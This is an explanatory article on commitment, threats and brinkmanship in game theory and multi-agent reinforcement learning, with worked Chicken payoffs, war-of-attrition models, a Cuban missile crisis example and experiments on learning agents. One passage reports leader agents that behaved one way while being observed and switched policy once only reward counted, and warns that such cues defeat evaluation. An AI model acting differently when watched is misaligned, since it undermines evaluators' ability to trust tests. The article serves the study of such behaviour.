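# Emergent commitment and brinkmanship strategies in multi-agent learning

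## What do threats, commitments and brinkmanship mean for agents that learn?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several software agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Some of these environments are contests in which each agent earns the most if the other gives way, and both do badly if neither does. People in that position, from union negotiators to governments with nuclear weapons, bind themselves in advance, threaten one another and run risks on purpose. To test whether learning agents come to do the same, researchers need definitions they can check against the agents' behavior, because the agents usually do not explain their intentions.

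### The game of Chicken

The usual model of such a contest is Chicken, named after a dare in which two drivers head straight at each other. Each driver can swerve or go straight. Each does best by going straight while the other swerves, and both do worst if both go straight. Biologists call the same game hawk-dove and use it to study two animals competing for a resource. The payoffs below come from experiments with learning agents in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020). The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

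| | Column player swerves | Column player goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player swerves** | 30, 30 | 0, 40 |
| **Row player goes straight** | 40, 0 | −30, −30 |

Game theorists label the four payoffs with letters. T, the temptation, is the 40 for going straight against a player who swerves. R, the reward, is the 30 that each gets when both swerve. S, the sucker's payoff, is the 0 for swerving while the other goes straight, and P, the punishment, is the −30 that each gets when both go straight. In Chicken, S is higher than P, so the best reply to a player who goes straight is to swerve, and the right action depends on what the other player is about to do. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, P is higher than S, and a player does best to defect whatever the other does.

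A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. *Elements of Game Theory* (Georgiou, 2015) describes a quick way to find the equilibria in which neither player randomises. One marks the row player's best payoff in each column and the column player's best payoff in each row, and any cell with both payoffs marked is an equilibrium. In this game, the row player's best payoff is 40 if the column player swerves and 0 if the column player goes straight, and the column player's best payoffs mirror these. The equilibria are therefore the two cells where one player goes straight and the other swerves. Each player prefers a different equilibrium, and the payoffs provide no basis for choosing between them.

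There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each player randomises so that the other is indifferent between its actions. Suppose the column player goes straight with probability *q*. The row player then expects R(1 − *q*) + S*q* from swerving and T(1 − *q*) + P*q* from going straight. These are equal when (T − R)(1 − *q*) = (S − P)*q*, which gives

*q* = (T − R) / ((T − R) + (S − P)) = 10 / (10 + 30) = 1/4.

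T − R is what a player gains by going straight against someone who swerves, and S − P is how much better a player does by swerving against someone who goes straight. If both go straight with probability 1/4, players who calculate perfectly but cannot coordinate still crash in one of every sixteen meetings on average. Each player expects 30 × 3/4 = 22.5, which is less than the 30 each would get if both always swerved, but a little more than the 20 each would average by taking turns at winning. In equilibrium, at least, making the crash worse makes it less likely. If the crash payoff is −300 instead of −30, *q* falls to 1/31, the chance of a crash falls to 1/961, and each player's expected payoff rises to about 29.

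### Why the first visible move wins

Now suppose the row player moves first, in full view. If the row player goes straight, the column player gets 0 by swerving and −30 by going straight, so it swerves and the row player gets 40. Moving first has this effect only because the column player sees the move and the row player cannot take it back.

Schelling (1956) based his account of bargaining in *An Essay on Bargaining* on the idea that a party can gain by giving up some of its own freedom of choice, provided that the loss is irreversible and the other side knows of it. In one of his examples, a driver speeds up until he can no longer stop. The other driver sees this and has to avoid the collision, because only he still can. Commitment means fixing one's own action, or attaching a penalty to changing it, so that the other side adapts to it.

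Schelling also described how the tactic fails. If two bargainers mail each other binding final offers, each may sign before the other's letter arrives, and then neither can retreat from a position the other cannot accept. The equivalent in Chicken is two drivers who each lock their steering wheel without seeing the other do the same.

A partial commitment can be enough to make the other player yield. Suppose the row player visibly commits to going straight with probability *p*. The column player expects 30(1 − *p*) from swerving and 40(1 − *p*) − 30*p* from going straight, so swerving is the better choice once *p* exceeds 1/4. This is why threats that leave something to chance can work. When the column player swerves, the row player expects 30 + 10*p*, so with these numbers it still does best to commit completely.

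### Learning by trial and error

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, or into a probability for each action. In a single round of Chicken, the policy is just the probability of going straight. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers. The agent begins by acting more or less at random, and training makes actions that led to higher reward more likely and other actions less likely. In a repeated game, the same agents play the same game many times in a row. The policy can then depend on earlier rounds, and the agent is trained to maximize its total reward over all rounds, often with later rounds counting for less.

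Under the payoffs in the table for Chicken, if the partner goes straight with probability *q*, an agent that switches from swerving to going straight changes its expected reward by 10 − 40*q*. Training therefore pushes it towards going straight when the partner does so less than a quarter of the time, and towards swerving when the partner does so more often. But the partner is learning too, so *q* changes. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that each change in one agent's strategy alters what is best for the others, while the usual training methods improve each agent's policy without accounting for how its actions will affect the others' later learning. An agent trained this way is called an independent learner. In Chicken, the agent that happens to go straight slightly more often pushes its partner towards swerving, which raises the expected reward for going straight, so two independent learners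 tend to settle into fixed roles, with one going straight and the other swerving.

Behaviour is emergent when nobody programmed it and no separate reward encouraged it. For example, punishment is emergent if an agent learns to punish its partner while receiving only the game's payoffs, but not if the designer added a bonus for punishing.

It is hard to tell from a single action whether an agent is making a commitment or a threat. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, argued that cooperativeness is a property of policies rather than elementary actions, and the same is true of commitment and threat. An agent that goes straight in the seventh round may be holding to a fixed course, punishing what its partner did in the sixth, or giving the best reply to a partner that always swerves. What an agent can learn also depends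 on what it can observe. An agent with no record of earlier rounds cannot threaten its partner, because it cannot make its action depend on what the partner did. Finding no threats among such agents is therefore weak evidence that learning agents don't develop them.

### How to recognise each behaviour

Watching which of two trained agents wins does not show whether the winner is committed to its strategy. *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (2025) reports an experiment in which two agents learned to reach their targets without colliding. One came to move in a straight line every time, while the other went around it at a slight disadvantage to itself. The first agent's behavior looks like commitment, but going straight is also the best reply to a partner that always makes way. An agent ready to swerve at the first sign of resistance would have behaved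 the same way.

The difficulty is greater with threats. Schelling noted that the more certain it is that someone will carry out a threat, the less likely they are to have to, so a threat that works perfectly leaves no punishments to observe.

So the researcher has to change the partner. The basic test freezes the agent's policy and replaces its training partner with a scripted one that goes straight every round. An agent that was only giving the best reply to a yielding partner will swerve and get 0, if it has learned to respond to what its partner does. A committed agent will keep going straight and get −30 each round. The researcher needs two more scripted partners to distinguish commitment from threats and brinkmanship, one that always swerves and one that resists for some rounds and then yields.

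| Learned behaviour | Partner always swerves | Partner never yields | Partner resists, then yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best reply | Goes straight | Swerves | Swerves at first, then goes straight |
| Commitment | Goes straight | Goes straight, at −30 a round | Goes straight throughout |
| Threat | Does not punish | Punishes, at a cost to itself | Punishes refusals, stops after compliance |
| Brinkmanship | Keeps the risk low | Raises the risk in steps | Raises the risk, stops when the partner yields |

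A threat here is a policy of harming the other side if it does not comply, even though doing so also harms the agent making the threat. Schelling distinguished threats from statements of one's own interests. A firm that says it will cut its price if a competitor does may only be describing what would suit it anyway. A driver who threatens to ram a car that does not give way has no wish to ram it, either before or after the other driver refuses.

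An agent in repeated Chicken might swerve as long as its partner swerves, and go straight for one round after the partner has gone straight. A partner that goes straight while the agent swerves gains 10 once, but in the punishing round it gets at most 0 instead of 30. It therefore does better to comply if it gives the next round more than a third of the weight of the present one. The punisher earns 40 if the partner swerves during the punishment, and is worse off only if the partner also goes straight, in which case both get −30. An agent that punishes a partner that then backs down may therefore just be taking the higher payoff. Only a partner that never yields can show whether the agent will punish when doing so lowers its own payoff.

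Test partners of this sort already exist. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes a suite of test environments that includes a version of Chicken in which agents meet unfamiliar hawks, unfamiliar doves, and bots that play dove until a partner plays hawk against them. The best strategy against these retaliating bots is probably to play dove until near the end of the episode, then switch to hawk when the bots have no time left to retaliate. This suggests a further check on any apparent threat, which should have less effect on a capable partner as the last round approaches.

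Brinkmanship means deliberately raising the risk of mutual harm, step by step, until one side yields. A single game of Chicken with simultaneous moves doesn't allow gradual escalation, so the test needs a repeated or drawn-out version. The researcher measures the agent's probability of going straight after each possible history, which can be read directly from a policy that outputs probabilities. Against a partner that never yields, this probability is also the chance of a crash in that round. It should rise while the partner resists, and the level at which the agent gives up measures its resolve, meaning how much risk or harm it will accept before yielding. A rise alone is weak evidence of brinkmanship, because a policy might become bolder every round regardless of what the partner does. To check for this, the researcher can script the partner to yield in the third round of one trial and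 the sixth round of another. The risk should stop rising in each trial when the partner yields.

Changing the partner also matters more generally, because agents that train together adapt to one another's habits. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) warn in *Melting Pot 2.0* that this can be mistaken for progress until the agents meet an unfamiliar partner. Garrido-Merchán (2026) similarly argues in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that, outside fully cooperative settings, an agent's average reward against its training partners measures the pair rather than the agent's own policy. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) gives an example from the game of Chicken. One type of player, labelled AH, had a large advantage over learners that had to adapt to its brute-force play, but two AH players ended in mutual harm and stayed there.

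The test with an unyielding partner can also mislead. An agent whose partners always yielded in training has never faced this situation, and it may fail to yield only because training never shaped its behaviour there. Repeating the test on several separately trained copies helps, since an accident of training should not produce the same behaviour in all of them.

Whether an agent is committed also depends on whether it keeps learning. An agent with frozen weights may go straight forever, but if training resumes, the loss of 30 a round will tend to teach it to swerve. Garrido-Merchán lists frozen weights as the reinforcement learning counterpart of a credible commitment, and adds that a leader that can be retrained is not committed. Researchers who report a committed agent should therefore say whether it held firm only while its policy was fixed or also through further training, and for how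 many rounds.

An agent may also behave differently when it is being observed. *Stackelberg POMDP* (2022) tests for this in a game where a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. The follower forms its response in one phase, and only a separate phase counts for the leader's reward. Leaders that could tell the two phases apart earned 0 per round, against −0.8 for leaders that could not. They did better by playing one policy while the follower formed its response and then switching to another. The same trick would defeat the test with an unyielding partner, so the agent must have no cue, such as a round counter that restarts or an evaluation marker, that distinguishes the test from ordinary play.

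## Why would anyone risk a disaster that hurts both sides?

A threat of certain disaster is hard to believe, because carrying it out would also hurt the player who made it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* and *Arms and Influence*, Schelling proposed threatening a risk of disaster instead, which he called a threat that leaves something to chance. He compared the two sides to climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since the fall would kill both, but either can move closer to the edge, where the footing is poor. The other may then give in before one of them slips.

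*We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) describes brinkmanship as a deliberate and controlled loss of control. Before the other side answers, a player sets up a process that may end in disaster if the answer is no. The player controls how likely disaster is but can no longer decide whether it happens.

### How much risk is enough, and how much is too much

Two players in Chicken are both swerving, which gives each of them 30 under Hutter's payoffs. Player A demands that B keep swerving while A goes straight, which would give A 40 and B 0. If B refuses, disaster follows with probability *p* and each player loses 30. If disaster doesn't follow, both continue to get 30. A knows that 20% of opponents never yield, whatever the risk, and that the rest maximise their expected payoff.

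An ordinary B gets 0 by yielding and 30(1 − *p*) − 30*p* = 30 − 60*p* by refusing, so it yields only if *p* exceeds 1/2. When it does, A expects

0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × (30 − 60*p*) = 38 − 12*p*,

which beats the status quo of 30 only if *p* is below 2/3. The threat therefore works above 1/2 and is worth making below 2/3.

| Risk *p* if B refuses | Ordinary B | A's expected payoff | Overall chance of disaster |
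|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Refuses | 6 | 40% |
| 0.55 | Yields | 31.4 | 11% |
| 0.80 | Yields | 28.4 | 16% |
| 1.00 | Yields | 26 | 20% |

Threatening certain disaster makes every ordinary opponent yield, but it leaves A worse off than demanding nothing, because one opponent in five refuses anyway. A threat that is slightly too weak is much worse, because every opponent refuses and A runs the risk of disaster every time.

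The range depends heavily on the share of opponents who never yield, *s*. A gains only when *p* is below (1 − *s*)/(6*s*). Once *s* reaches 1/4, no level of risk is both high enough to make B yield and low enough for A to gain. When *s* is below 1/7, A gains even by threatening certain disaster, although a smaller risk would still serve A better.

A worse disaster calls for a smaller risk. If each player loses 300 in a disaster instead of 30, the useful range of *p* runs from about 0.09 to 0.12. A risk of 0.10 then gives A the same 31.4 as before, with a 2% chance of disaster instead of 11%. Compared with the status quo, A also loses as much from the disaster as B does. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, rejects the common belief that a credible threat must hurt the opponent more than the one who carries it out.

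This calculation assumes that A can bind itself to creating the risk. Once B has refused, A would get 30 by backing down and only 30 − 60*p* by going ahead. If A is free to reconsider, it will back down, and B will expect that. A therefore needs a process that starts without a further decision, such as a patrol with standing orders or, for a software agent, a policy that it cannot revise during the contest.

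A must also be able to stop the process if B complies. Any chance *r* that disaster strikes even after B yields makes yielding less attractive to B and winning less valuable to A. With these payoffs, the useful range disappears once *r* exceeds about 3%. Dixit and colleagues make the same point about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. If Soviet leaders doubted that President Kennedy could restrain his generals, they had little to gain by giving in.

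### A contest that lasts until someone yields

In most real contests, both sides create the risk, and it builds up over time. Economists call this kind of contest a war of attrition. Holding out harms each side more the longer it lasts, and whoever holds out longer wins the prize. Here the harm is the risk of disaster.

Suppose that yielding gives 0, winning is worth *V* and disaster costs each player *D*. While both resist, disaster arrives at a constant rate *λ*, so in a short interval d*t* it strikes with probability *λ*d*t*. Look for an equilibrium in which each player yields at some constant rate *μ*. A player willing to randomise must be indifferent between yielding now, for 0, and resisting a little longer. In that short interval it wins *V* with probability *μ*d*t* and loses *D* with probability *λ*d*t*. If neither happens, it is back where it started, with a position worth 0. Indifference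 therefore requires

*μV* = *λD*, so *μ* = *λD*/*V*.

The contest ends when one player yields, when the other yields, or when disaster strikes. Disaster comes first with probability

*λ* / (*λ* + 2*μ*) = *V* / (*V* + 2*D*).

With *V* = 10 and *D* = 100 this is 10/210, or 4.8%.

The chance that the contest ends in disaster does not depend on the rate *λ*. If the situation becomes twice as dangerous per minute, both players yield twice as fast, so the contest lasts half as long on average, which offsets the added danger. Nalebuff (1986) also analysed a continuous-time war of attrition in *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence: The Neutrality of Escalation*, and the subtitle would fit this result.

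A worse disaster is less likely. Raising *D* from 100 to 1,000 lowers the probability of disaster from 4.8% to 0.5%. The expected loss, which is *D* times that probability, hardly changes, going from 4.8 to 5.0. Greater losses don't always make conflict less likely in other models. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) found that the probability of conflict in a simple bargaining game can rise or fall as the losses from it grow.

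On average, the players also gain nothing by fighting over the prize. Each wins 47.6% of the time, which is worth 4.76 on average, and loses the same amount on average to disaster. Both could have had the same expected payoff by yielding at the start. For the Chicken payoffs, where *V* is 40 and *D* is 30, the formula gives a 40% chance of disaster, compared with 6.25% in a single simultaneous round. The drawn-out contest is much more dangerous partly because the players can no longer both swerve and take 30 each.

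In other equilibria, one player will never yield and the other, knowing this, yields at once, so disaster never happens. Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti (2022), in *Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty*, list the multiplicity of equilibria among the main difficulties in applying such models. So V/(V + 2D) is the chance of disaster when two identical players have found no way to settle who yields, but not in every contest.

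The randomised equilibrium also makes an implausible prediction about real contests when the players differ. Suppose A would lose 200 in a disaster and B would lose 100, with *V* still 10 for both. B must then yield at rate 20*λ* to keep A indifferent, while A yields at only 10*λ*. As a result, A wins twice as often as B, despite having more to lose. Décamps and colleagues studied firms competing in a market with fluctuating conditions, and found that unequal players cannot randomise gradually in this way. In their mixed equilibria, a player randomises only when conditions reach particular isolated levels.

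For *λ* to cancel, both players must also be able to respond to the danger. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, modelled a conventional war between nuclear-armed states in which neither side makes any further decisions once fighting starts. A nuclear exchange arrives at rate *n*, and the war ends conventionally at rate *α*/(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the defender's chance of winning. If *n* equals *α*, a war between evenly matched sides ends in a nuclear exchange 20% of the time. If one side has a 90% chance of winning, this falls to about 8%, because the war tends to end sooner. In this model, a higher *n* does make disaster more likely. For learning agents, this suggests checking whether they can observe the danger and act on it before the contest ends.

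### When each side must guess the other's resolve

Uncertainty about the opponent is a more natural reason for contests to drag on. Robert Powell (1988) modelled a nuclear crisis as a sequence of bargaining moves in which neither state knows the other's resolve. Each state might hold out because its opponent may be about to give way.

In models where players compete only in how much risk they will bear, the military balance has almost no role. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, therefore let the challenger choose how much force to bring. More force raises both the challenger's power and the risk of disaster. The challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. Schram thinks Powell's result explains restraint, as in the Kargil War between India and Pakistan, but not the Soviet repression of Hungary in 1956. If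 danger accumulates with time, a state may prefer overwhelming force because it ends the conflict quickly. *Threading the Needle* (2025) offers another way to handle the tradeoff between power and risk, a conventional operation that can succeed within the escalation limits the challenger has chosen.

Dixit and colleagues built the most detailed numerical example, a model of the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy announced a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles. After nearly a week of public confrontation, the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, agreed.

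The model divides the crisis into thirteen daily steps. Each day both sides choose whether to concede. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth −1, and both get 0 if they concede on the same day. Disaster is worth −*C* to a player, where *C* is known only to that player and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. About one player in ten has a *C* below 1, and so prefers disaster to losing and never concedes. If neither side concedes, disaster strikes with a probability that rises each day, and the players can affect that probability only by conceding.

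The solution is a falling series of thresholds. On each day, a player concedes if its *C* is above that day's threshold, so those who fear disaster most drop out first. Dixit and colleagues found the thresholds by working backwards from the last day, when continued defiance by both sides is certain to end in disaster. A player exactly at the last threshold must be indifferent between conceding and defying, which requires

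*C*₁₃ = 1 + (*C*₁₂ − *C*₁₃)/*C*₁₃.

The fraction is the gain from defying, weighted by the odds that the opponent concedes that day. The equation holds when *C*₁₂ is 1.42 and *C*₁₃ is 1.19. Similar equations connect the earlier days.

| October 1962 | Risk if neither concedes | Concede if *C* is above | Chance that each side concedes that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1% | 9.85 | 1.5% |
| 20 | 6% | 5.92 | 14% |
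| 22 | 10% | 4.33 | 14% |
| 24 | 20% | 2.89 | 18% |
| 26 | 50% | 1.80 | 23% |
| 27 | 75% | 1.42 | 21% |
| 28 | 100% | 1.19 | 16% |

The risk rises every day, but towards the end each side becomes less likely to concede, because only the toughest players are left. If the crisis reaches 27 October, the chance of disaster on that day alone is close to one half.

Dixit and colleagues call the inputs informed guesses. They based the middle of the risk series on Kennedy's estimate of 20% when the blockade began, and they report that changing the maximum of *C* to anything between 5 and 20 made little difference. They put the probability of disaster over the whole crisis near 60%.

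The thresholds imply a much lower chance of disaster when it is calculated from the first day of a crisis. Disaster on 22 October, for example, requires that both sides have a *C* below 4.33, which has a probability of 0.433², or 19%. It also requires that none of the earlier risks came true, which has a probability of 77%, and that the 10% risk comes true that day. Multiplying these gives 1.4%. The probabilities for all thirteen days add up to about 16%. That is still an alarming chance of nuclear war, but most of the simulated crises end early because one side concedes.

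In the model, fewer than one crisis in a thousand is still unresolved on 28 October, as the Cuban missile crisis was. Dixit and colleagues infer that both sides must have been very hard-line, but allow that both may instead have underestimated the risk until the last two days. The second explanation fits the history better. The Soviet leadership decided on 22 October, before Kennedy's televised speech, that it would not let the crisis lead to war, and then spent several days looking for a better deal. The early steps are also hard to interpret as a contest, because Kennedy kept his discovery of the missiles secret until that speech.

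### Repeated demands without a binding promise

The example with a single demand relied on A being unable to change its mind. Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, showed that a player who can make repeated demands does not need that commitment. In their model, neither side can commit to anything, an aggressor demands a continuing stream of payments from a victim, and a war would hurt both.

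If the aggressor can only threaten all-out war, it can extract nothing from the victim. War ends the relationship, so carrying out the threat after the victim refuses would hurt the aggressor and gain it nothing. Because the victim knows this, it refuses.

Suppose now that the aggressor can take a visible action that starts a war only with probability *p*. It demands 10 per period, and war would cost it 30 per period forever. The victim stops paying. Both sides expect that if the aggressor does nothing, the victim will never pay again, so doing nothing is worth 0. If the aggressor takes the risky action and war doesn't start, the payments resume. The risk is therefore worth taking if 10(1 − *p*) ≥ 30*p*, or *p* ≤ 1/4. The aggressor takes it to protect its future income, which exists only because the action will probably not start a war.

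The victim expects the aggressor to repeat the risky action for as long as the victim refuses to pay, so it does better to pay. Schwarz and Sonin found that the aggressor can sustain any demand smaller than the victim's loss from war. In that equilibrium, the victim always pays, so the aggressor never has to run the risk.

One example is the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London who held secret letters about Louis XV's preparations to invade Britain. Publishing them would have embarrassed the king but also ruined d'Eon, so the French court at first dismissed his demands. D'Eon then published a pamphlet with a few fragments and hints. The court let him stay in England and paid him an allowance.

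This weakens the case that brinkmanship requires commitment. A shared expectation that one unpunished refusal ends all future payments takes the place of commitment. But other expectations are just as consistent. In one equilibrium, the victim never pays. In others, the aggressor takes the risky action on a regular schedule, say every five years, because it would lose its credibility if it skipped one. Some of these equilibria end in war. The victim must also be able to see each risky action, or the aggressor gains nothing from taking it.

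### What if the players misjudge the risk?

All these calculations assume that the players know how likely disaster is. During the Cuban crisis, even officials within the US government disagreed about this. Dixit and colleagues report that Daniel Ellsberg, then a junior adviser, and his immediate superiors put the chance of war between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. Kennedy's estimate was at least twenty times higher. Ellsberg later concluded that the higher estimates had been right, and that his own had been too low because he had not known how much control the leaders were losing. A local Soviet commander had an American spy plane shot down without Moscow's approval, and the officers of a Soviet submarine considered firing a nuclear torpedo that the Americans did not know it carried.

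In the single-demand example, each extra point of risk, *p*, lowers B's expected payoff from refusing by the same amount. An ordinary B who is unsure of *p* but right on average therefore makes the same choice as one who knows it. A consistent error can change that choice. If A creates a risk of 0.55 but B believes it is 0.30, every opponent refuses, the chance of disaster rises from 11% to 55%, and A's expected payoff falls from 31.4 to −3.

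The war of attrition is just as sensitive. If both players believe disaster arrives at only a fraction *k* of its true rate, they yield at *k* times the rate they should, and the chance of disaster becomes *V*/(*V* + 2*kD*). With *V* = 10 and *D* = 100, a tenfold underestimate raises that chance from 4.8% to 33%, and a twentyfold underestimate to 50%. The chance of disaster is independent of its rate only when the players know that rate. A learning agent could easily underestimate the rate of a rare disaster, because it learns about the risk from the disasters it has experienced, and early in training there may have been none.

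The Cuban model answers part of the objection. It doesn't assume that leaders control the risk, and it allows each side to be wrong about the other's resolve. But it still assumes that both sides know each day's probability of disaster. Dixit and colleagues address that gap by advising leaders to start with small risks, raise them gradually, revise their view of the opponent and be ready to reverse. This advice helps only if signs of growing danger appear before the disaster.

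Pauly and McDermott (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, question where the chance comes from. After an accident or a false alarm, a leader still has to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and a rational leader would not. They quote Powell's own concern that, if the irrational act is implausible, "there is nothing to be left to chance". They argue that anger, fear and misread intentions make the decision itself unpredictable enough to frighten an opponent.

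Without changing the mathematics, *λ* could be treated as the rate at which leaders make terrible decisions. It would then vary between leaders and probably rise when the opponent applied pressure. The danger would come from the players themselves, not from outside them as the models assume. A trained agent doesn't get angry, but if it samples its actions at random, it can also take a step that its average behaviour would not predict.

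Historians also disagree about whether brinkmanship works. In a note on a book by Reiter, Gleditsch reports that Reiter found essentially no historical case in which brinkmanship successfully coerced an opponent. The Cuban missile crisis is the standard counterexample, but Kennedy promised Khrushchev not to invade Cuba and secretly offered to remove American missiles from Turkey. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the Soviet withdrawal was due to fear of war and how much was due to these concessions.

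## Do agents that ignore each other's learning end up with one that never yields?

Two independent learners that play Chicken against each other usually end up in fixed roles, with one always going straight and the other always swerving. This happens even when the game and the learning rule are the same for both. Each learner shifts towards whichever action currently gives it the higher reward. Unlike the players in models of brinkmanship, it doesn't estimate the other's resolve or calculate the risk of disaster.

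### Why a small lead grows

Let *p* be the probability that agent A goes straight and *q* the probability that agent B does. Gradient learning changes each probability at a speed given by the derivative of that agent's expected payoff, *V*. With Hutter's payoffs, this derivative is the familiar gain from going straight instead of swerving:

∂*V*ₐ/∂*p* = 10 − 40*q* and ∂*V*ᵦ/∂*q* = 10 − 40*p*.

Both derivatives are zero at *p* = *q* = 1/4, the mixed equilibrium, so a pair that starts exactly there stays there. To see what happens to any other pair, add and subtract the two equations:

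d(*p* + *q* − 1/2)/d*t* = −40(*p* + *q* − 1/2) and d(*p* − *q*)/d*t* = 40(*p* − *q*).

The first equation means that learning corrects the two agents' average boldness when it is too high or too low. The second means that any difference in boldness between them grows exponentially. Mathematicians call such a point a saddle point, because a marble on a saddle rolls towards the middle from the front or back but falls off at the sides.

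In the run below, A starts at 0.51 and B at 0.49. Both update at the same time with a step size of 0.01, and a probability that would fall below 0 or rise above 1 stops at that limit.

| Update | A goes straight | B goes straight | Chance of a crash | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 25% | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 7.8% | 22.8 | 19.7 |
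| 8 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 4.3% | 29.1 | 17.3 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0 | 0% | 35.4 | 13.8 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 40 | 0 |

At first both agents become more cautious, because each faces a partner that goes straight about half the time. But A's lead grows by 40% with every update. By the fourth update B goes straight less than 1/4 of the time, so A gains by becoming bolder, which makes B go straight even less often. Each change B makes is an improvement against A's current policy, but B still ends up with nothing.

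A smaller lead only delays the split. If A starts 0.0002 ahead instead of 0.02, the split takes about 14 more updates. Larger updates can prevent it. If the penalty for a crash is 300 instead of 30 and the step size stays the same, the first update sends both agents to 0, which erases A's lead. They then move up to 0.1 and back to 0 together indefinitely.

In *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013) analysed all two-player, two-action games in this way. Their results imply that, with very small updates, two agents playing Chicken end at one of the two equilibria where only one agent yields, unless they start exactly equally bold. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two actions match and the other wins if they differ, so the only equilibrium is mixed. *Agentic Markets* (2025) shows gradient learners spiralling away from that equilibrium.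 Chicken also has a mixed equilibrium, but learners that leave it can settle at one of the other two, which are stable.

The proof assumes that each agent can see the other's exact probabilities and that a single number describes each agent's policy. Neither is true of a neural network learning from sampled rewards. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018) shows that in games with continuous strategies, gradient learners can settle at points that are not equilibria. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether more complex agents also split into roles.

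Hutter tried a slightly richer policy, in which each agent could also react to a prediction of what the other would do. Two ordinary gradient learners still split into one that always went straight and one that always swerved. Small differences in their random starting parameters determined which was which. Between them they averaged 20 per round, but would have received 30 each if both had swerved. Most pairings in *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* also settled on fixed actions in one-off Chicken, although in a few, one player kept choosing about evenly between its two actions.

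### Agents that share a policy or change partners

Developers often train a single network by having it play against itself. Then *p* and *q* are equal, so neither side can get ahead. Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024), in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a version of hawk-dove where a hawk gets 2 against a dove, which gets 0, two doves get 1 each, and two hawks both lose. A single agent learning against itself reached the mixed equilibrium from every starting point they tried. Under Hutter's payoffs, such an agent would keep crashing into its own copy in one meeting out of sixteen.

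Bouteiller and colleagues also simulated 200,000 separate learners, pairing them at random before every update. Most slowly became nearly pure hawks or nearly pure doves, while the population average settled at the mixed equilibrium. After 10,000 updates, it was still unclear whether every agent would end up in one of the two groups.

Roles of this sort don't prevent crashes. Under Hutter's payoffs, a quarter of such a population would be hawks, so two hawks would still meet in one of every sixteen encounters. Bouteiller and colleagues remark that if the pairs were permanent, each pair would end up with exactly one hawk and one dove, as the equations above predict, but they did not run that experiment. An agent in a larger group has to know whom it is facing to avoid crashes.

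### Two agents crossing a grid

In *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves*, Aryaman Reddi and Glenn Vinnicombe looked for the same split in a task with no actions labelled "swerve" or "go straight". Two agents started at the edges of a 64 by 64 grid, and each had to reach the opposite side. An agent received a reward for arriving, a large penalty for colliding with the other agent or leaving the grid on the wrong side, and a small penalty for every time step. Each saw an image of the grid showing both agents' positions and its target, along with the last few frames. Both agents were deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the total future reward of each possible action.

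The agents started from symmetric positions but learned asymmetric routes. When they faced each other, one went straight across and the other first stepped out of its way. When their paths crossed at right angles, one went straight and the other waited for it to pass. Reddi and Vinnicombe report that the agent that happened to find the reward first became the one that went straight. It could improve its route while the other was still wandering, so by the time the other had learned to reach its target, the first was already going straight across.

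They had expected a symmetric solution in which both agents shared the burden of avoiding each other, but under the experiment's payoffs that would be wasteful. An agent that makes way still reaches its target, only a little later, and a detour lowers its payoff by about the same amount whether or not the other agent also makes one. One detour is enough to prevent the collision, so a second would only reduce their combined payoff. In Hutter's version of Chicken, by contrast, the pair has a combined payoff of 60 if both swerve and only 40 if one does. The grid experiment therefore shows agents dividing a small loss unequally rather than one taking a prize from the other.

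Reddi and Vinnicombe don't report how many times they repeated the training or how often the agents collided, before or after settling into their roles. They also give no figures for the claim that the first agent to find the reward becomes the bold one. The result is good evidence that two deep learners can fall into these roles, and it agrees with the theory, but it is weak evidence of how often they do. Reddi and Vinnicombe published their code, so other researchers could measure that fairly easily.

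### Pecking orders among six agents

*Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024) reports the most thorough experiment on independent learners in Chicken. The researchers trained 300 populations of six agents each with PPO, a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update can change a policy. In every episode, the six agents played one round in random pairs. A hawk got 5 against a dove, which got −2. Two doves got 0 each, and two hawks got −10 each. Each agent had its own network and observed only an index number identifying its opponent.

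They counted one agent as dominant over another if it played hawk at least 55 percentage points more often than the other when the two met. In the four populations they show in detail, every pair developed such a relationship. In a strict ranking, the top agent played hawk against everyone, the bottom agent played dove against everyone, and those in between played hawk against the agents below them and dove against those above. At the mixed equilibrium for these payoffs, by comparison, each agent would play hawk with probability 5/13, and both agents would play hawk in about 15% of meetings.

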